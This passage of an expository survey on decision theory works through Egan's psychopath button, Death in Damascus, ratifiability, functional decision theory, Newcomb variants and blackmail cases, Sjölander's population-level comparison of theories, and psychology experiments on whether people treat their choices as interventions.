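| Either, with equal probability | 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| Go | 0.1 | 90 | 10 |

The values are interventional, so each row uses one probability for both options. Whichever city he settles on, the other then looks much better. If he follows CDT and keeps his beliefs up to date, he will set off for Aleppo, turn back, and set off again. An EDT agent doesn't have this problem, because conditioning gives both cities a value of 10 and she can pick either.

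### The psychopath button

In Egan's best-known case, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live in a world with them than die, and he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, assigns 10 to pressing successfully, −100 to dying and 0 to doing nothing. If p is Paul's probability that he is a psychopath, then

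value of pressing = −100 × p + 10 × (1 − p) = 10 − 110p

Suppose Paul starts out 5% confident that he is a psychopath. Pressing the button is then worth 4.5, so CDT recommends it. If deciding to press raised his confidence to 90%, pressing would be worth −89, and CDT would recommend not pressing. The recommendation changes when his confidence is 1/11, or about 9%.

Deciding not to press is unstable too. In Arntzenius's version, people who don't press are certainly not psychopaths, so once Paul has decided against pressing, he should think that pressing would be safe and worth 10.

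### Where the belief enters the causal model

Let M be 1 if Paul is a psychopath, B be 1 if he presses the button, and Y be the outcome. Arrows run from M to B and from both of them to Y, so the model factorises as

P(M, B, Y) = P(M) × P(B | M) × P(Y | M, B)

An intervention on B deletes the middle factor and leaves P(M) unchanged. At any one moment, Paul therefore evaluates both options using the same probability that he is a psychopath. But P(M) is a belief he holds at a particular time, and neither the graph nor the intervention determines which time to use.

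The belief changes because Paul also uses the model in its original form, with the arrow from M to B, to interpret his own deliberation. Let r be his probability that he will press. If his beliefs about what each act would indicate stay fixed,

P(M = 1) = 0.9 × r + 0 × (1 − r) = 0.9r

His initial 5% corresponds to an r of 1/18. As r rises, so does P(M), and each new P(M) goes into the interventional formula. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco calls this "decision dependence" and attributes it to combining CDT's formula with Jeffrey conditioning, a rule for revising beliefs when something becomes more probable without becoming certain.

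If Paul were sure that his choice was independent of his being a psychopath, his belief about M would stay at 5% even when he expected to press, and he should press. But in Egan's story pressing is strong evidence of psychopathy, so the two are not independent. Paul therefore has to evaluate his act as an intervention while predicting it as an event with ordinary causes.

### Acting on the earlier belief

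One answer is that Paul should use the belief he had before deliberating, and press. Arntzenius can see why a causal decision theorist might say this. Pressing is evidence that Paul is a psychopath but does not make him one, just as taking both boxes does not empty the opaque box.

But Paul would be acting on a belief he no longer has. With his finger on the button, he thinks he will probably die if he presses it, and he could still take his finger away. It is hard to see why his earlier belief should count for more than his present one.

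Arntzenius's own objection is that Paul can foresee his regret. This violates what Arntzenius calls Piaf's maxim, after the singer of "Non, je ne regrette rien", which says that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. An agent who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem may be sorry that the opaque one is empty, but she doesn't wish she had left the other one behind. Paul, by contrast, already wishes he had chosen differently before he presses the button.

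### Deliberating until nothing changes

Arntzenius therefore recommends a procedure that Brian Skyrms developed. When Paul finds that pressing looks better, he raises r a little instead of becoming certain that he will press. He then revises his belief about being a psychopath and calculates again.

| Probability that he will press | Probability that he is a psychopath | Value of pressing |
|---|---|---|
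| 1/18 (5.6%) | 5% | 4.5 |
| 8% | 7.2% | 2.1 |
| 10/99 (10.1%) | 1/11 (9.1%) | 0 |
| 20% | 18% | −9.8 |
| 100% | 90% | −89 |

Not pressing is always worth 0. Above the middle row, pressing looks better and r goes up, while below it pressing looks worse and r comes down. If he adjusts gradually enough, Paul ends up about 10% confident that he will press and 9% confident that he is a psychopath. (Arntzenius prints 10/110 and 9/110 for these two figures, but at 9/110 pressing would still be worth 1.)

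Arntzenius shows that such a resting point exists whenever there are finitely many acts and states and small changes in the agent's beliefs lead only to small changes in the revised beliefs. In Newcomb's problem, the only resting point is certainty that one will take both boxes. In the Damascus case, with the numbers above, the man reaches a resting point when he thinks he is equally likely to stay and to go.

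Both options are then worth 0, so the calculation gives Paul no reason to prefer either. Arntzenius says that decision theory evaluates Paul's beliefs about his acts at the end of deliberation, not the acts themselves, and admits that this view is "odd, to say the least". Schwarz similarly says that CDT implies that a rational agent would become undecided about pressing and unsure whether he is a psychopath, not that he would decide to press.

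Joyce reached a similar position in 2012 for a different reason. He held that Paul should use all the information he can get just by deliberating before he acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joyce and Arntzenius agree that Paul may regret whatever he does, but only Arntzenius thinks this counts against the act. Joyce therefore considers both pressing and not pressing permissible. Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood object that deliberation ought to settle on an option.

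Perhaps Paul could adopt a mixed strategy, a plan that gives him a 10/99 chance of pressing. If we average the values of the two acts, the plan is worth 0 and gives him nothing to regret. But *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (Plommer 2015) shows that this average can be wrong.

Plommer gives the example of two brothers, Tom and Tim, who are coming from an animal shelter and are either both cats or both dogs, with equal probability. A $100 bet at even odds that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is a bet that he is a dog. But if you have to bet on "dog" when Tom turns out to be a cat and on "cat" when he turns out to be a dog, you are certain to lose, because Tom's species determines which bet you make.

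Paul's plan has the same flaw if psychopaths are more likely than others to end up pressing. The probability that he presses and is a psychopath is 0.9 × 10/99, or 1/11, and the probability that he presses and is not a psychopath is 0.1 × 10/99, or 1/99. The plan is worth −100/11 + 10/99, or about −9. Given the same beliefs, pressing for certain and not pressing are each worth 0, so he has reason to drop the plan as soon as he adopts it. Plommer gets −4.3 from slightly different probabilities.

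Paul could avoid this by letting dice decide, since the roll doesn't depend on whether he is a psychopath. But then pressing the button because of the roll would be no evidence that he is one, and Egan's story requires pressing to be evidence of that.

The man in Damascus faces the same issue if he tosses a coin to choose his city. If Death could foresee only that he would toss it, the man has an even chance of surviving and no reason to regret the toss. The coin does not help if Death could foresee where he would go. Plommer thinks the story must be read the second way, because its point is that nobody can cheat Death.

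Arntzenius also likes resting points because they connect decision theory with game theory. If all the players in a game start with the same beliefs, initially treat one another's choices as independent, and know how everyone revises their beliefs, then the resting points of their deliberation are exactly the game's Nash equilibria. These are the combinations of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only her own.

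### Requiring that a choice still look best once made

Richard Jeffrey proposed a test instead of a process. A decision is ratifiable if the chosen act has the highest expected utility under the probabilities the agent would have after finally deciding on it. Jeffrey wanted EDT to recommend taking both boxes, and the test favours that choice. An agent who has decided on one box should think it is probably full, but also that she would get 1,000 more by taking both. If she has decided on both, she still prefers both.

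Paul Weirich and William Harper later combined the test with CDT's formula. Applied to the button, it gives:

| Decision | Probability that Paul is a psychopath | Value of pressing | Value of not pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 0.9 | −89 | 0 |
| Do not press | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Neither decision is ratifiable, and in Damascus neither city is. A rule that permits only ratifiable decisions therefore condemns everything these agents could do.

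One repair is to fall back on another rule when no option is ratifiable. *Problems for Decision Theories* (2008) describes lexical ratificationism, a proposal of this kind that Egan considered and rejected. The agent prefers ratifiable options to unratifiable ones and otherwise goes by conditional expected utility. Paul would then not press the button, since the conditional expected utility is −89 for pressing and 0 for not pressing. But anyone who thinks EDT gives bad advice should worry about relying on it whenever no option is ratifiable.

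Gallow and David Barnett have each proposed another repair, which scores an option by comparing it with the alternatives. With two options, an option's score is its value minus the other's value, both calculated on the supposition that the agent chooses the option being scored. Pressing scores −89 − 0 = −89 and not pressing scores 0 − 10 = −10, so Paul should not press. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes scores 1,000 and taking one scores −1,000. In Damascus, both cities score −80, which seems right for a symmetrical case.

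The rule gives these verdicts, which many people want, using only interventional values. Jack Spencer objects that it sometimes forbids an option the agent is going to take, even though that option has better prospects than all the others, given what taking it indicates.

### Egan's charge against causal decision theory

Egan thinks the button refutes CDT. He argues that it is generally irrational to choose an option that one confidently expects to cause the worse outcome, and CDT tells Paul to do exactly that. The problem comes from the feature that made CDT attractive. CDT ignores what Susan's smoking indicates about her genes, which seems right, but it also ignores what pressing the button indicates about Paul. Egan made the same objection to CDT in the case of sending fire engines to Alexandria.

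In a companion case, Mary is deciding whether to shoot Alfred. A hit is worth 10 to her, a miss −10 and not shooting 0. She has practised and thinks she would probably hit him, but she knows that most people who shoot have a brain lesion that spoils their aim. Suppose she now thinks she would hit with probability 0.7, but would lower this to 0.2 if she learned that she was going to shoot. Learning this would reduce the value of shooting from 4 to −6. Egan reports that some people don't find it clear that Mary would be irrational to shoot, but almost everyone thinks Paul would be irrational to press.

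However, Egan's principle rules out too much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Ahmed objects that in some other problems Egan's analysis makes every option irrational. Damascus seems to be such a problem, since the man confidently expects that whichever city he chooses will be the worse choice. Even Paul, if he decides not to press, should expect that pressing would have turned out better. His two mistakes differ in size, which Gallow and Barnett's scores take into account and Egan's principle does not.

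Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, also argues that Egan's examples add nothing to whatever case Newcomb's problem already makes against CDT. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* likewise holds that the button is not a counterexample, given what causal decision theorists accept about Newcomb's problem. Causal decision theorists already tell people to take both boxes, although those who do usually end up poor. The comparison is fair in that both acts are evidence of a bad outcome. But someone who has taken both boxes still thinks she chose the better act, whereas Paul, once he has decided to press, does not.

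A better reply is that CDT gives the verdict Egan wants for a man who is 90% sure he is a psychopath, which is not to press. It recommends pressing only if his probability of being a psychopath is below 1/11, and Paul's can't stay that low while he expects to press. Egan's objection therefore succeeds against a version of the theory that uses only Paul's initial belief. If the theory lets him deliberate to the end, the remaining objection is that it permits pressing when it should forbid it. This is a smaller fault, but it is still one if almost everyone is right that Paul shouldn't press.

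The intuition that Paul should not press may come partly from caution. Solomon argues in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* that considering risk aversion makes the case less troubling for causalists. For example, a cautious Paul might give death a weight of 10% when its probability is only 5%. Pressing would then be worth −10 + 9 = −1, and he would refrain even on his initial belief. But if he started out 1% confident that he was a psychopath, doubling the weight of death would still leave pressing worth 7.8, so the same caution would not stop him.

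All these replies assume that Paul is choosing between acts. *Cheating Death in Damascus* questions that assumption and evaluates the decision rule that produces the act.

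## Intervening on the act, the disposition or the decision rule

The man in Damascus keeps changing his mind because he supposes he could go to either city while the entry in Death's book stays the same. *Cheating Death in Damascus* has him suppose instead that his way of deciding led him to a different city. Death predicted his choice by studying that way of deciding, so the entry would be different too. In a causal model, these two suppositions are interventions on different variables.

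### A variable for the decision rule

The fork in Newcomb's problem had the agent's predisposition at the top. MacDermott and colleagues replace the predisposition with her decision rule, the standing procedure that turns her beliefs and observations into an act. In their models, every variable has a "mechanism", an extra cause that fixes how it depends on its other causes. The act's mechanism is the decision rule, and the forecast's mechanism is the predictor's method, which depends on the agent's rule because the predictor has studied how she decides. In a simplified graph, arrows run from the rule to both the act and the forecast, and from each of these to the winnings.

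The agent can use this graph in three ways, with q again standing for the probability that the opaque box is full:

| Operation | Opaque box only | Both boxes | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on the act | 990,000 | 11,000 | EDT |
| Intervene on the act | 1,000,000q | 1,000,000q + 1,000 | CDT |
| Intervene on the rule | 990,000 | 11,000 | Functional decision theory |

An intervention on the rule keeps both arrows that lead out of it, so it changes the forecast as well as the act. The results match EDT's, but in EDT the act is evidence about the rule, and so about the forecast, whereas in the last row the forecast is an effect of the rule, which the agent sets.

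*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) introduced the theory in the last row, usually called FDT. An FDT agent treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results.

FDT differs from EDT when the correlation between act and outcome doesn't come from the agent's decision rule. Susan's gene doesn't depend on how she makes decisions, so under FDT she should smoke. But Yudkowsky and Soares consider the smoking case a poor test, because if everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking would no longer be correlated with the gene.

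They prefer a case of blackmail. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. It then sends her a letter asking for $1,000, but only if she either has no termites and will pay, or has termites and won't pay. The letter explains all this.

Once she has the letter, paying would be good news, because it would mean that she has no termites. EDT therefore recommends paying even if she knows her own inclinations, so the tickle defence doesn't help. CDT recommends refusing, because paying has no effect on termites. FDT also recommends refusing, but on the basis of a comparison between rules. With a rule of paying, she would get a letter and lose $1,000 whenever the house is sound, while with a rule of refusing she would never pay and termites would be just as likely.

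Setting the rule also stops the man in Damascus from wavering. Yudkowsky and Soares make Death a perfect predictor, value survival at $1,000,000 and add a cost of $1,000 for fleeing. Death will be waiting wherever the man's rule sends him, so FDT tells him to stay and save the $1,000. A CDT agent who deliberates until his confidence stops changing ends up 50.05% confident that he will stay, and values staying and fleeing at $499,500 each. If someone then offers him a truly random coin that Death can't predict, for $1, he refuses, because by his calculation letting the coin decide is also worth $499,500. He refuses even though the coin would give him an even chance of living and he is certain to die without it.

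This is a serious objection to CDT, though it depends on when the agent gets the offer. A CDT agent who could buy the coin well beforehand, and who treated his later choice of city as something to predict, would foresee his death and buy the coin.

### When the agent can see into both boxes

Now suppose that both boxes are transparent. The predictor has put the million in one of them only if the predictor forecast that the agent would take that box alone on seeing it full. Making the forecast conditional on her seeing the box full keeps the problem consistent. If the predictor simply forecast what she would do, she could falsify every forecast by taking that box alone when it was empty and both boxes when it was full.

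EDT and CDT recommend taking both boxes once the agent sees what they hold, as in the version where she could look inside the opaque box first.

A rule for this problem has to specify what to do in each case. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the four possible rules have these average results:

| If the million is there | If it is not | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Take one box | 990,000 |
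| Take one box | Take both | 990,010 |
| Take both | Take one box | 10,010 |
| Take both | Take both | 11,000 |

FDT recommends the second rule, so an agent who follows it will leave a visible $1,000 behind. Besides intervening on the rule, she has to evaluate each rule without taking her observation into account, which MacDermott and colleagues call being "updateless". If she intervened on the rule but conditioned on seeing the million, taking both boxes would again be better by $1,000.

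Most philosophers think she should take both boxes here. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a case from Derek Parfit. You are dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take you to the city if you will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She can't make you pay, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether you will. Suppose that being left behind is as bad as losing $1,000,000. If your rule is to pay, your average loss is 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990. If your rule is not to pay, it is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000. EDT and CDT both tell you not to pay once you are safely in the city, so the driver will probably leave you in the desert.

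Many people think it is rational to pay the driver and also rational to take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the two problems as equivalent, and conclude that these intuitions are too sensitive to wording to be worth much. They admit that the driver's case has a moral side. That probably explains some of the difference, since you have given your word to someone who saved your life but owe the predictor nothing.

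### Playing against an exact copy

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) consider a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

Let p be the probability that the copy cooperates. Intervening on the agent's act does not change p, so cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. CDT therefore recommends defecting. Conditioning on the act gives 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so EDT recommends cooperating.

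The effect of intervening on the rule depends on what we mean by changing it. Both programs come from the same source code. We could alter the program on one machine after the code has produced it. This physical change has no effect on the other machine, so defecting is still better by 1. Or we could imagine that the source code produced a different program wherever anyone ran it. The copy would then change too, and cooperating would be better by 1. MacDermott and colleagues call this second kind of dependence logical, which is the kind FDT uses.

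Yudkowsky and Soares use calculators as an example. Two working calculators that add 6288 and 1048 will both show 7336, even if they are at opposite ends of the universe and different species built them. Neither result causes the other, and they need not have a common cause. The results agree because both calculators compute the same function.

MacDermott and colleagues work out what each procedure recommends in the three problems. "Applied to the rule" means the agent evaluates rules without conditioning on her observations.

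| Procedure | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both | cooperate |
| CDT | both | both | defect |
| EDT applied to the rule | one box | one box | cooperate |
| CDT applied to the rule | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

So only the game against a copy requires logical dependence. Its drawback is that the agent has to suppose something mathematically impossible. If her function in fact outputs "cooperate", it does so necessarily, just as 6288 + 1048 is necessarily 7336. It is unclear what else would be true if it output "defect". For a physical rule, an experimenter could assign rules to agents at random before the predictor examined them and see how they fared. But MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody knows, even in principle, how to discover logical effects by experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares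 call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

EDT applied to the rule avoids the problem, because it needs only statistics about agents with different rules. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to disagree only in doubtful cases such as Susan's.

### How far upstream to intervene

In Newcomb problems, an act is correlated with a state that it does not influence, but different causal structures can produce this correlation. One way to classify the problems is by where someone would have to intervene to change the state.

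| Variable set from outside | Changes Susan's cancer risk? | Changes Newcomb's forecast? | Changes the copy's choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's act | No | No | No |
| The agent's own disposition | No | Yes, if the predictor has yet to examine it | No, if the copy already exists |
| Whatever produced the disposition | Yes, if it is the gene | Yes, if the predictor has yet to examine the result | Yes, if it is the code before copying |

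The further upstream we intervene, the more changes. If we went back as far as Susan's gene, even her cancer would depend on the variable we set. But she can't choose her genes, so this gives her no reason to abstain. Anyone who evaluates acts by intervening upstream of them therefore has to explain why we should stop at the rule. FDT stops there on the grounds that a decision is identical to the output of a rule. In CDT we intervene on the act itself, on the grounds that only the act is still open by the time the agent chooses. Neither argument requires the choice to be an intervention in the technical sense, and Schwarz pointed out that it need not be one.

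Programmers can intervene at more than one of these points. Soares and Fallenstein argue that programmers who can change one program after it has been copied should make it defect, in line with CDT, but that programmers writing a program that will play against its own copy should make it cooperate. A programmer who follows CDT would agree with both recommendations, because a change to the code affects both players only if it is made before the copying. The online post *Decision theory* similarly distinguishes setting a single agent's act from setting her "innards", the physical circuitry between her senses and her actions.

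Choosing a whole plan is not the same as choosing a rule in this sense. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, consider an agent who alternates between acting and observing. Let h be everything she has done and seen so far, s a hidden state of the world, a her next act and e her next observation. They represent adopting a plan as a series of interventions, one for each act in it, and prove that

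P(e | h, do(plan)) = P(e | h, do(a)) = sum over s of P(s | h) × P(e | s, h, a)

The proof uses truncated factorisation, which deletes the factors for all the acts in the plan, leaving a product of probabilities for the hidden state, the next observation and all the later ones. The factors for the later observations sum to 1 over every possible series of them. The formula then depends on the plan only through its first act, so under CDT an agent gets the same probabilities whether she considers a plan or one act at a time.

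This doesn't hold for EDT. Suppose a parasite makes people fond of cats, and an agent can pay a doctor to test for it and remove it before she meets any kittens. She plans not to stroke any kitten she meets. If she conditions on her whole plan, she takes it as evidence that she is healthy and skips the doctor, but if she conditions on one act at a time, she goes to the doctor.

The theorem is also consistent with the finding that CDT recommends taking one box when it is applied to the decision rule, because a plan in Everitt and colleagues' model is a list of acts, and no arrow runs from it to the forecast.

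### If you're so rational, why aren't you rich?

People who take one box in Newcomb's problem usually leave with a million dollars, and people who take both usually leave with a thousand. Defenders of EDT have long used this as an argument against CDT. But Greene (2018) points out in *Success-First Decision Theories* that the argument also works against EDT, because EDT agents end up poor too when the boxes are transparent.

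Greene thinks the argument is about which variable an experiment should manipulate. If an experimenter assigns acts and controls for the forecast, everyone who takes both boxes will get $1,000 more than they would have by taking one. If the experimenter instead assigns decision theories and lets the predictor examine each person afterwards, the people whose theory recommends one box will usually get $1 million. Both experiments measure causal effects, so someone can favour taking one box without giving up causal reasoning. Greene places this view in a tradition that includes David Gauthier, Edward McClennen and Christopher Meacham, who wanted a closer connection between rationality and success.

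### What if everyone followed the same theory?

Sjölander works out the second kind of experiment mathematically, supposing that a policy-maker could get a whole population to follow some decision theory d, for instance by teaching it. Sjölander measures the theory by E(U(d)), the average utility that would result if an intervention made everyone follow it.

Sjölander adds two variables to the causal model. D is the theory an agent follows, and M is the agent's own model of the world, which may be wrong. An agent whose model is m chooses the act a that maximises one of these quantities:

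| Theory | Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | E(U given A = a; m) | Average utility among people who do a, according to m |
| CDT | E(U(a); m) | Average utility if everyone did a, according to m |
| Personal decision theory | E(U(a, ε) given ε; m) | This agent's own utility if she did a, according to m |

Here ε is the setting of the exogenous variables that identifies the agent. Personal decision theory, or PDT, is Sjölander's own proposal.

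The theorems assume that agents have correct beliefs about the quantity their own theory uses, though they may be wrong about the quantities other theories use. For a PDT agent, this means knowing exactly how each act would turn out for her. The theorems also assume that a theory affects utility only through the acts it leads to. That would be false if, say, following CDT made people unhappy by making them too introspective.

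1. Under the first assumption, all EDT agents choose the same act as one another, and so do all CDT agents, because their theories use only population averages and everyone has these right.
2. Under both assumptions, CDT does at least as well as any theory that makes everyone perform the same act. It picks the act with the highest average utility when everyone performs it. It therefore does at least as well as EDT.
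3. Under both assumptions, PDT does at least as well as any theory, because each agent gets the highest utility available to her.

In Susan's population, everyone would smoke under CDT and nobody would under EDT, so CDT does better by 5 units, the value of smoking. PDT's advantage is easiest to see with drug B, where it would raise the recovery rate from 60% to 100%, as a perfect test would, because the patients whom the drug harms would avoid it.

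But PDT does better here because its followers know more. A CDT agent who knew how she would respond to the drug would use that knowledge too, since CDT, as most philosophers understand it, uses all the agent's evidence. Sjölander suspects that some authors have had something like PDT in mind. We therefore learn more from the third theorem about the value of knowing one's own case than about the merits of CDT.

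### The result for Newcomb's problem

In Sjölander's model of Newcomb's problem, A is 1 if the agent takes both boxes and 0 if she takes one, and Y is 1 if the forecast was "both" and 0 if it was "one". The small prize is x and the large one is z, so the winnings are

U := x × A + z × (1 − Y)

Background factors such as age, sex and education influence the agent's theory, her beliefs, her act and the forecast. The graph has no arrow from the act to the forecast, but it has one from the theory to the forecast, because following a theory may affect things the predictor can detect, such as eye movements or brain activity. This arrow violates the second assumption, since the theory can affect the winnings other than through the act, so the last two theorems no longer apply.

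We can still calculate the measure directly:

E(U(d)) = x × P(A = 1 if everyone follows d) + z × (1 − P(Y = 1 if everyone follows d))

CDT and PDT agents take both boxes. EDT agents take one, provided that the forecast "both" is more common among people who take both boxes than among people who take one, by a margin greater than x/z. Sjölander also assumes that theories which lead everyone to the same act lead to the same forecasts, so PDT does exactly as well as CDT. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of the forecast "both" would be higher if everyone followed CDT than if everyone followed EDT. Then

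E(U(CDT)) − E(U(EDT)) = x − z × Δ

CDT therefore does better exactly when Δ is less than x/z, which is 0.001 for the usual prizes.

| What the forecast is like | Δ | Advantage of CDT over EDT |
|---|---|---|
| It depends only on age, sex and education | 0 | $1,000 |
| It responds very slightly to the agent's theory | 0.01 | −$9,000 |
| It is 99% accurate whichever theory people are made to follow | 0.98 | −$979,000 |

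We can't tell from the predictor's record which row we are in. Suppose education strongly influences which theory people follow, and the predictor looks only at education. The forecasts could be 99% accurate in the existing population. But if the policy-maker taught everyone a new theory without otherwise changing their schooling, the forecasts would stay the same and Δ would be zero. An EDT agent takes one box if the observed correlation is above 0.001, whereas the policy-maker should want people to take one box only if the causal effect is above 0.001.

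When Δ is large, the result supports taking one box, but not EDT in particular. Any theory that leads everyone to take one box does equally well, and that would include FDT if it had this effect.

People may do better still under a theory that has them randomise. Suppose they take both boxes with probability p, and let q(p) now be the probability that the predictor forecasts "both". Their average winnings are x × p + z × (1 − q(p)). If q always rises with p at a rate below x/z, taking both boxes for certain is best, and if the rate is always above x/z, taking one for certain is best. Otherwise a mixture may be best. For example, suppose the predictor knows p exactly but forecasts "both" only when p is above one half. People who follow a theory with p equal to one half would then win $1,000,500 on average, more than under either pure theory.

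### Good rules and good acts

A causal decision theorist can accept all of this. The policy-maker intervenes on people's theories, so by CDT's own standard the policy-maker should teach people to take one box if Δ is large enough. It doesn't follow that someone whose boxes are already in front of her should take only one. On this view, a rule can be good to have even though some of the acts it requires are bad.

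CDT agents make this distinction about themselves. Everitt and colleagues imagine a contract that costs $300,000 and obliges the agent to pay a further $2,000 if she takes both boxes. A CDT agent will sign it before the forecast but not after it, because signing beforehand makes taking one box the better act and the predictor will foresee this. With a 99% accurate predictor, she can expect $690,000 if she signs before the forecast and $11,000 if she doesn't.

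She would not sign a similar contract to stop herself smoking, because it wouldn't affect her genes. Yudkowsky and Soares credit this contrast to Simon Burgess and take it to show that Newcomb's problem and the smoking case differ in a way that matters to decisions. CDT explains the difference by what the contracts cause, so it isn't committed to the view that an agent without a contract should act as if she had signed one.

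Gibbard and Harper, like Lewis, argued that agents who take both boxes end up poorer because problems like Newcomb's unfairly punish rational behaviour. These agents have usually had worse options, and they make the most of them. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a problem is unfair if it rewards people for the theory they follow, as it would if a predictor gave a million dollars to anyone who always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet. But they argue that Newcomb's predictor responds only to what people will do, not to how they decide, so anyone can earn the million by predictably taking one box. They admit they have no precise definition of a fair problem.

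Yudkowsky and Soares also think that agents who follow a correct theory should approve of following it. They consider it a sign that CDT is wrong that, by its own standard, agents should stop following it in future problems of this kind if they can. FDT agents don't need contracts to bind themselves, because they already act as they would have committed themselves to act. Burgess and Joyce accept that a rational agent may want to bind her later self and, if she hasn't, may act against the plan she would have liked to commit to.

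Following FDT can also lead to an avoidable loss, as in another blackmail case from Yudkowsky and Soares. A blackmailer will publish something that costs the agent $1,000,000 unless she pays $1,000, but makes the threat only after predicting that she will pay. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly predicts payment 0.09% of the time. The agent always gets the threat and loses $1,000 if her rule is to pay, but loses only 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average if her rule is to refuse. Under FDT, she should therefore refuse, even when the threat has arrived and she knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her. She then loses $1,000,000 when she could have lost $1,000. If the error rate were above 0.1%, FDT would recommend paying.

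Yudkowsky and Soares accept this verdict because agents who refuse lose less on average. That is a good reason to become or build such an agent before any blackmailer has made a prediction. It is a much weaker reason to refuse for someone who has already received the threat, cares only about her own losses and will never face another blackmailer. Refusing can no longer prevent this threat, and the $900 average includes the cases in which no threat was made.

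## How people treat their own choices in experiments

Philosophers have argued for half a century about whether people should evaluate their choices as interventions, and psychologists have tried to find out whether they do. Sloman and Hagmayer (2006), in *The causal psycho-logic of choice*, proposed that people deliberate by imagining an intervention in a simplified causal model. If that is right, people already reason roughly as CDT recommends, and we would expect those who accept the story about the gene to tell Susan to smoke.

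### The same statistics, two causal stories

To test the proposal, experimenters need a case where conditioning and intervening lead to different choices. They can describe a correlation between an act and a good outcome, then tell one group that the act causes the outcome and another that a hidden factor causes both. Under EDT, the correlation is a reason for both groups to choose the act, but under CDT it is a reason only for the first group.

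Nichols and Danks (2007), in *Decision Making Using Learned Causal Structures*, report that Sloman and Hagmayer found in 2005 that people wanted to perform an act when it caused the outcome and were comparatively indifferent when it did not. Under CDT, indifference is the right attitude to an act that has no drawbacks and no effect on the outcome.

Hagmayer and Sloman's *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions* (2009) reports the main test, which consisted of four experiments. In the first two, people chose according to the causal structure rather than the statistical relation between acts and outcomes. In the other two, they treated choices and interventions similarly. The second finding matters because someone can reject a useless act just by asking whether it would help, without any view about what her choice is evidence of. To regard her choice as an intervention, she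 must also think that it is no evidence about the hidden factor.

Danks (2014), in *Decision Making via Graphical Models*, reviews this and related work and finds substantial evidence that people think about their own acts in this way. People with grey hair are more likely to be over fifty, but people don't expect dyeing their hair grey to make them older.

In these experiments, people read descriptions of what caused what. Nichols and Danks tested whether people could also learn this from examples. They showed 48 students a series of plants, some treated with one or both of two fertilisers, and then paid each student a dollar if the fertiliser they chose made a new plant bloom. When only one fertiliser worked, 45 students chose it. When both worked but one was stronger, 39 chose the stronger one.

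In a further experiment, 16 students read about a fertiliser that works by adding nitrogen to the soil. Applying nitrogen directly would make a rose bloom with probability 0.8, and they would earn $1 if it did. The fertiliser would work with probability 0.6, and they would earn $3 if it did. Eleven chose the fertiliser, which has an expected payoff of $1.80, compared with $0.80 for applying nitrogen directly. So most of these students took account of both causal strength and payoffs. But nothing in either experiment caused both the treatment and the blooming, so an EDT agent would have made the same choices.

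People may also be doing something simpler than imagining interventions. Danks describes a shortcut that Björn Meder and colleagues proposed in 2010. The agent uses causal knowledge only to decide which acts could cause the outcome, then picks the one with the highest ordinary conditional probability of success. In a large simulation, the shortcut did almost as well as the full calculation, though Danks knew of no experiment testing whether people use it.

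People who took the shortcut would also ignore an act that is merely a sign of the outcome, so comparing a direct cause with a common cause can't rule out the shortcut. A better test would use an act that both helps to cause the outcome and shares a cause with it, like Papineau's expensive school. Parents who took the shortcut would credit the school with the whole 28-point gap in pass rates, when it contributes only 10 points.

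### Acting for the sake of a sign

An older experiment seems to show the opposite. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in circulating cold water, exercise, and then put the arm back in. According to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023), the students thought they were in a study of the "psychological and medical aspects of athletics". The experimenters told some of them that people with a long life expectancy tolerate the cold for longer after exercise, and told the others that they tolerate it for less time. The students' tolerance shifted in the direction they believed was a sign of a long life expectancy.

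In the story the participants heard, a healthy heart causes both the change in tolerance and the long life. Keeping an arm in the water can't improve anyone's heart, so under CDT they had no reason to try.

The students were not necessarily following EDT. A student who knows she is forcing herself to hold on can hardly take her endurance as a sign of a healthy heart. As in the tickle defence, she therefore has little reason to try even under EDT, unless she fails to notice that she is trying.

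Most of the students denied that they had tried. Dinámicas Grupales reports that only 20% of the nine who admitted it thought they had the healthier heart, compared with 60% of those who denied it. We would expect this if people understand that an act they have forced is not evidence of its usual causes. With only nine people in one group, though, the difference depends on a few answers.

Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman (2014), in *Effort denial in self-deception*, explain such results with a model in which people divide their belief between two causes of their actions: their own free choice and something outside their conscious control. Because they are unsure how much each contributes, they can give more weight to whichever suits them. In causal terms, they intervene on the act but interpret it as if they had only observed it.

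In one experiment, women who believed that pain tolerance was a sign of their future skin quality changed their tolerance in the favourable direction, but their reports of how hard they had tried changed in the opposite direction. In a second experiment, people showed the same pattern when searching for hidden pictures, a task they believed measured self-control.

The denials might also be true. If someone expects the water to be easier to bear after exercise, it may feel less cold, and she will then tolerate it for longer with less effort. This would explain the results on pain without self-deception. It is a less natural explanation of the picture search, because that task involves no pain.

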